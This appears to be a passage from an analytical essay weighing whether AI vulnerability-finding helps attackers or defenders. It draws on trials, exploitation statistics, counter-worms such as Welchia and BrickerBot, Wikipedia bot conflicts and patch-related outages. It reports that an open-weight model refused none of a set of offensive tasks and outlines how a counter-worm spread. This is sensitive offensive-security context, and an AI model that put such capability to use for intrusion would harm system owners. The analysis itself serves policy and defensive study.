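In the model, even a modest lead is valuable. Suppose defenders can find 80% of 100 flaws while attackers, using an older model, find 50%. The attackers are left with 10 usable flaws. They would have 16 if both sides had the same tools as the defenders, and 40 if the positions were reversed. A maintainer who does not qualify for early access could be at that last disadvantage against an attacker who has obtained it.

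A lead helps defenders only if they can find and fix flaws before it runs out. Suppose a company spends two months searching for flaws, the software's maintainers use the whole of a 90-day disclosure period, and users then take 43 days, Verizon's median, to fix the flaws completely. The total is 193 days, a little over six months. That would be just about in time on Epoch AI's estimate, but on the lower end of AISI's estimate, attackers would have an equally good model before the maintainers had released their patches.

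Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for a far shorter period, two weeks, while selected security companies tested the model. That is enough time to find some serious flaws, as the 22 found in Firefox show, but hardly enough to fix them and deliver the patches.

When attackers catch up, they can do so cheaply. AISI paid about $85 for one long simulated attack using Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated that the same amount of processing would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

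### Trials, and what attackers have used so far

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of automated attack and defence in *Cybersecurity AI*. They ran 23 matches on a commercial training platform. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4. This gave 46 attempts at each role.

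| Result | Successes out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence appears easier than attack in the first two rows, and the difference is statistically significant, but it is no longer significant under the two stricter criteria. Those criteria matter because attackers can still get in if a defender patches one flaw and leaves another open, and a defender who breaks the service causes some of the harm an attacker would. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins.

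Balassone and colleagues interpret this as near-parity, but 46 attempts are too few to support that conclusion. On the strictest criterion, the results are consistent with anything from a defender's advantage of 4 percentage points to an attacker's advantage of 30. That criterion also disadvantages defenders, because it counts a defence as failed if the defending agent patched nothing, even when no attacker got in. Of the 46 attacks, 33 failed to gain access.

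The setting was artificial in ways that helped both sides. The defenders began with full control of their machines, while the attackers had only an address. The attackers faced software that the platform's designers had deliberately made vulnerable, but 15 minutes was often too short for an attack with several stages. People had to redirect some of the agents. Two of the researchers, including Mayoral-Vilches, work for the company that makes the tool they tested. The results are still useful because they show that which side is winning can depend on how a successful defence is defined.

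VulnCheck's data come from real attacks. By July 2026, Garrity had identified 1,061 published flaws found with AI's help, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws published in that half-year was about the same. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025, although far more flaws were being published. Garrity concludes that the danger has been real but modest, and that access to advanced models has so far probably helped defenders more than attackers.

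The 1.3% is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after publication, as Garrity points out, so the figure will rise. People also publish flaws to get them repaired, so a list of published AI discoveries contains mostly defenders' finds. An attacker who discovers a flaw with AI does not announce it, and if the flaw later comes to light, nobody may know that AI was involved.

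By contrast, Google's count, which runs to the end of August 2026, shows a marked rise in exploited flaws. The two organisations use different lists, and VulnCheck's is much longer, with 495 newly exploited flaws in six months. VulnCheck's data also stop before the PaperCut campaign. Together, the counts suggest that the surge in AI discoveries had not caused a matching surge in attacks by the middle of the year, but that the position may have worsened since.

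### The harder job and the better position

Those who think AI favours attackers mostly argue that attackers have the easier task. An attacker needs only one way in and can keep trying. If an automated attempt works one time in ten, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, and the attacker loses little from the failures. A defender whose patches are right 80% of the time, roughly the rate of the better contest systems, has only about a 1% chance of getting 20 in a row right. The defender also has to keep the service running throughout, the task on which the agents in the trial did worst.

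Defenders also have more to sort through. Mayoral-Vilches argues that the scarce skill is now deciding which flaws matter, rather than finding them. The DARPA contest tested this on a small scale by sending the systems 13 reports of supposed flaws, five of them false. Among the systems that rejected any reports, the top two judged ten and nine correctly. At that rate, a company with a thousand reports to assess would misjudge more than 200. An attacker with a list of a thousand possible flaws can try the most promising and ignore the rest.

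Balassone and colleagues give a technical reason to expect the opposite. They argue that language models are natural defenders because they are better at recognising patterns than at creating something new. That argument is no longer convincing, because a model that can turn eight out of 18 patches into working exploits has the kind of creativity that attackers need.

The defenders' better arguments concern their position. A company that sells closed software has its source code and the attacker usually does not, but this advantage is shrinking. Mythos Preview succeeded with 38% of the Windows patches without source code and 44% of the Firefox patches with it. The samples are small and the tasks were different, but lacking the code was clearly not much of an obstacle.

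The defender's advantage from controlling the network should last longer. A defender can disconnect a machine, remove an unneeded service or limit what a stolen password gives access to, and better AI does not give an outsider these powers. This is why Hutchins prefers hardening a network in advance to fighting inside it. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, so a model's success there overstates what it would achieve against a company that uses these powers well, though many companies do not.

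Software makers can also search their code before release, so that the flaws they find and remove are never released. The contest systems were especially good at finding flaws in new code. Of the 22 planted flaws they found that the standard testing method missed, 15 were in recent changes to a program, where the system knew which lines were new. A maker could run such a check on every change. But the finalists' systems ran on clusters of rented computers with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, and Zhang and colleagues note that individual developers and small teams need something cheap that runs on one machine.

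## Side effects: automated defences that did harm

Automated defences have done harm in four ways. They have broken the systems they were repairing, entered machines without the owners' permission, given attackers a ready-made means of attack, and treated innocent people as culprits. As an example of the first, the defending agents that Balassone and colleagues tested often patched a flaw but failed to keep every service running.

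### Worms released to do good

Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows and infected more than 100,000 computers in the week after 11 August 2003. Microsoft had published a patch in July, but many owners had not installed it. On 18 August somebody released a second worm, Welchia (also called Nachi), to install it for them. It worked like this:

1. An infected machine sent pings, short messages that ask whether a computer is switched on, to one address after another.
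2. When a computer answered, Welchia broke in through the flaw that Blaster used, or through an older one in Microsoft's web server software.
3. It removed Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's patch. According to SmarterMSP, a blog for technology firms, it helped only English, Korean and Chinese versions of Windows, and it would delete itself at the start of 2004.
4. The repaired machine began sending pings of its own.

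One ping is tiny, but if 1,000 machines in a company each send 100 a second, the network has to carry 100,000 pings a second plus the replies. Pearson (2003) warned university security staff in *Urgent* that several campus networks had slowed badly and that some universities were blocking all pings. Rowe (2003), replying from Oakland University, wrote that the worm had effectively stopped all traffic there, although the university was also dealing with the effects of a power cut.

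The antivirus company Symantec (2003) raised its rating of the Welchia worm from level two to level four. Large companies were reporting severe disruption inside their own networks, and the heavy traffic was keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Bekker (2003), in *White Hat Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, adds that Welchia made some Windows 2000 machines unstable and left a file-transfer server running on every machine it infected.

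Blaster was already declining by then. The number of infected machines trying to spread it had begun to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, and it halved roughly every 12 hours for about four days. Welchia did not eliminate Blaster, which was still circulating a year later. Nobody has a good count of the machines Welchia repaired, so nobody can say whether it prevented more harm than it caused. But much of the harm fell on organisations that had patched most of their computers and shared a network with a few unpatched ones.

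Mirai, which hijacked cameras and routers through their factory-set passwords, also prompted people to defend devices without their owners' permission. Researchers discovered one such defence, Hajime, in October 2016. It infected the same kinds of device, closed the network ports that Mirai used and displayed a message from an author who claimed to be securing the devices. By April 2017 it may have held 300,000 of them. Hajime contained no attack code, but restarting a device removed it and left the password as weak as before. Its author could also send new instructions to every infected device at any time, so the owners had to rely on a stranger not to misuse that control.

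BrickerBot, discovered in April 2017, destroyed insecure devices. It logged in with a default password, overwrote the storage and cut the connection. Its author claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices, though nobody has confirmed that figure, and argued that neither owners nor manufacturers would otherwise act. He was right that they had little reason to, but his approach left many owners paying for a replacement.

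These programs are the clearest examples of defences that emerged unprompted. Administrators must choose to use a blocklist, and a Wikipedia bot needs approval, but nobody asked for, paid for or agreed to Welchia. A counter-worm also seems to solve the deployment problem, because it reaches computers whose owners will never install a patch, but it can only do so by breaking in without their permission. That is illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States and the Computer Misuse Act in Britain, even when the motive is to help.

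The law also has a practical justification. A software maker can test a patch on the systems it supports and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Welchia's author could not test the worm on thousands of unfamiliar networks or recall it after releasing it. Governments have occasionally organised similar defences with a court's permission. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete intruders' software from hundreds of American mail servers without asking the owners first, though it left the owners to patch the underlying flaws.

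### A delete command that anyone could use

The volunteers' cancelbots also relied on a security flaw, since Usenet's servers accepted forged cancellations. Anyone who could write a short program, whatever their motives, therefore had the same power as Cancelmoose.

From late 1994, an unknown person cancelled messages in a group where people criticised the Church of Scientology, claiming that the messages infringed copyright. In September 1996 someone erased more than 25,000 messages in a few days, including many from groups for Jewish and gay users. The volunteers had shown that forged cancellations worked and had encouraged sites to keep honouring them, so the attacker did not have to break into any of the volunteers' systems.

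Sites could ignore all cancellations, but then they kept the spam. Scientology's critics wrote Lazarus, an automated defence against the misuse of automated cancellation, which announced each cancellation so that the author could post the message again. The lasting remedy was a redesign called Cancel-Lock. The author's software attaches a scrambled version of a secret to each message, and a later cancellation has to include the secret itself, which the server scrambles and checks against the original. This blocks strangers who forge cancellations, but it also blocks volunteers trying to remove other people's spam, because they don't know the secret either. Cancel-Lock became a formal internet standard only in 2018, long after most people had left Usenet.

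### Honest senders and new editors

Blocklists harm innocent people when a spammer shares a machine or a provider with them. SPEWS, an anonymous list from the early 2000s, did this deliberately. If a hosting company kept a spammer as a customer, SPEWS gradually extended the listing to the company's other customers so that they would complain or leave. People whose mail bounced could not appeal to the operators directly, because the operators gave no contact address.

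A blocklist can do harm even after it shuts down. ORDB, a volunteer list of open relays, closed in December 2006, but many mail servers kept checking it. In March 2008, its operators made it report every address on the internet as an open relay so that the servers' administrators would notice, and those servers began rejecting all their incoming mail.

An administrator who picks a blocklist sees less spam, but does not see the legitimate messages it blocks. Most of that loss falls on the senders, who had no say in the choice. The same mismatch between who decides and who bears the loss weakened Meta's action against fraudulent advertisers, but here it makes the defence too aggressive.

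On Wikipedia, automated defences have harmed new editors who mean well. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) investigated why the number of active editors on English Wikipedia had been falling since its peak of 56,400 in March 2007. One possibility was that newcomers had got worse, in which case more reverts would suggest that the defences were working. To test this, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Volunteers read each newcomer's first session of edits, without seeing the date, and judged whether the person was trying to help. The share who were trying to help had fallen by early 2006 but then stayed roughly constant, while the treatment of these well-meaning newcomers changed sharply.

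| Well-meaning newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

About 80 people in each sample were well-meaning, so the second row shows a fall from about 21 people to 9. Part of that fall could be chance, but a real decline is much more likely because survival did not recover in later years.

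It is less clear how much of the decline the reverts caused. Even if reverts drove away nobody in 2006 and every reverted newcomer a year later, survival would have fallen only from 25.6% to about 20.9%, a third of the actual fall. Deleted articles and reverts after the first session could account for more, but something else was probably discouraging newcomers too. Halfaker and colleagues also blame rules that had become harder for newer editors to change.

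The case against automation is weaker still. In a statistical model that controlled for several other influences, a revert cut a well-meaning newcomer's odds of staying by about 40%, and a revert made with a software tool cut the remaining odds by a further 88%. But the margin of error on the 88% runs from about 3% to 99%. Most of these tools were programs such as Huggle, which leave the decision to a person, rather than bots. ClueBot NG cannot have started the decline, because it did not exist until 2010.

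The study has better evidence on how the tools changed the way editors treated one another. On Wikipedia, someone whose edit is reverted is expected to raise it on the article's discussion page, and the person who reverted it is expected to reply. In 2010, editors who had reverted a newcomer by hand replied 56% of the time. Users of Huggle replied 7% of the time on average, and the main bots never did, although 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion after an automated revert. Many well-meaning newcomers had misunderstood the rules, and a person could have explained the mistake or fixed the edit instead of rejecting it.

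Wikipedia kept the tools and tried to treat newcomers better. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes a pilot of the Teahouse, which supports new editors and introduces them to the community. The Wikimedia Foundation later offered software that estimates separately whether an edit does damage and whether its author meant well, so a reviewer can correct an honest mistake without accusing anyone of vandalism. CommunityData's *Wikia rises and declines* links several such projects to the findings of Halfaker and colleagues, but cautions that nobody yet knew whether those findings held on other wikis.

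### The dispute over bots fighting each other

Wikipedia's bots were also accused of wasting effort on one another. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) counted how often bots reverted other bots in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted another bot 105 times over the decade, while the average person reverted another person 3 times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's work for years. The researchers concluded that even well-meant bots come into conflict, probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. News reports presented the reverts as a war between bots.

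The averages exaggerate the contrast, because bots make far more edits than people do. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. They noted that most of the disagreement was among bots maintaining links between language editions. They believed this disagreement had ended when Wikipedia moved those links to a central database, Wikidata, in 2013.

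Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, objected that a revert is not necessarily a disagreement. They used the move to Wikidata as their test case. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to English Wikipedia. It was deleting old links that Wikidata had made redundant, but a simple count of reverts would make it the most aggressive bot in the site's history. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had applied to the Bot Approvals Group in February, and the group approved the task within two days. He also obtained agreement from other language editions, with no major objections. The earlier study's data stop in 2010 and so do not include Addbot, but its method would have counted all these reverts as conflict.

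The replication covered seven language editions up to 2016, with about 562,000 cases of one bot reverting another in an article. The median gap between an edit and its reversal was 62 days, a long delay for bots in conflict, and in 94% of cases the other bot never reverted in return. Geiger and Halfaker used the short descriptions that bots attach to their edits to sort the reverts by purpose. About 96% were tidying links. When people rename an article, for example, bots redirect the old titles to the new one. If people disagree about the name and change it back, the bots have to undo their own or each other's work. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that genuine conflict between bots made up no more than 4% of the reverts, and probably about 0.5%, or some 3,000.

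Both researchers were experienced Wikipedians, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they may have been inclined to defend the system. Their experience also let them see what the bots were doing, and they published their data and code. A more serious weakness is that a malfunctioning bot can describe its edits falsely. In July 2016 CyberBot II, which was supposed to add archived copies of dead links, began deleting parts of references while describing each edit as a rescue. Another bot restored the references, CyberBot II removed them again, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages before CyberBot II's developer turned it off and fixed the bug.

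Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every genuine conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, although one, over how to format links in lists of mathematicians, lasted two and a half years. In a smaller follow-up, *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane examined samples of edits that four busy bots made in January 2019 and found no evidence of conflict between bots. However, one bot had been putting footballers in the wrong category, and its operator took two or three days to begin fixing the problem. A bot that makes the same mistake on thousands of pages can do more harm than two bots reverting each other on a single page, and counting conflicts between bots would not detect it.

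### Repairs that caused outages

CyberBot II's bug affected 15 pages, but security software runs on millions of computers, often with enough access to stop them working. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to the data its program uses to recognise attacks. The program crashed, and because it runs at the deepest level of Windows, the whole computer crashed too. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already spread automatically and disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Many would not restart until somebody repaired them by hand. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages.

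A run of outages in November 2026 raised the question of whether AI was making this problem worse by finding flaws faster than anyone could safely fix them. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the explanations in an Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

| Outage | Explanation given |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer |
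| Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected its hardware |
| Apple | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Patching of flaws in PHP, according to the director of national intelligence |

An NSA network that carries classified information went down on 17 November and appeared to be working again by the 20th, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after people patched the flaws, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance. The two explanations are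 compatible, since installing patches is routine maintenance.

For the other outages, the link to AI is much weaker. Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure, but did not explain what the original fix was for. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that banks also blamed hurried repairs of flaws found by AI. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that the senior Democrats on both congressional intelligence committees took a similar view. The administration's witnesses blamed patching but did not say AI had found the flaws, and Clayton testified that the incidents were unrelated. Even at the NSA, people presumably decided when to install the patches, so the outage was at most an indirect effect of automated defence.

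One of those Democrats, Jim Himes, accepted that faster patching could cause more outages but called the recent pace vital. Whether a company should hurry depends on the flaw. Suppose a week of testing would cut the chance of a patch causing an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and an outage would cost $1 million. The testing would then save $15,000 on average. If a successful attack would cost $5 million, the company should test first as long as the chance of such an attack during that week is below 0.3%. Attackers exploit only about one new flaw in 500 against anyone, so the company should test first for most flaws. A week would have been too long for the two PaperCut flaws of August 2026, which attackers were already using when the emergency patches came out.
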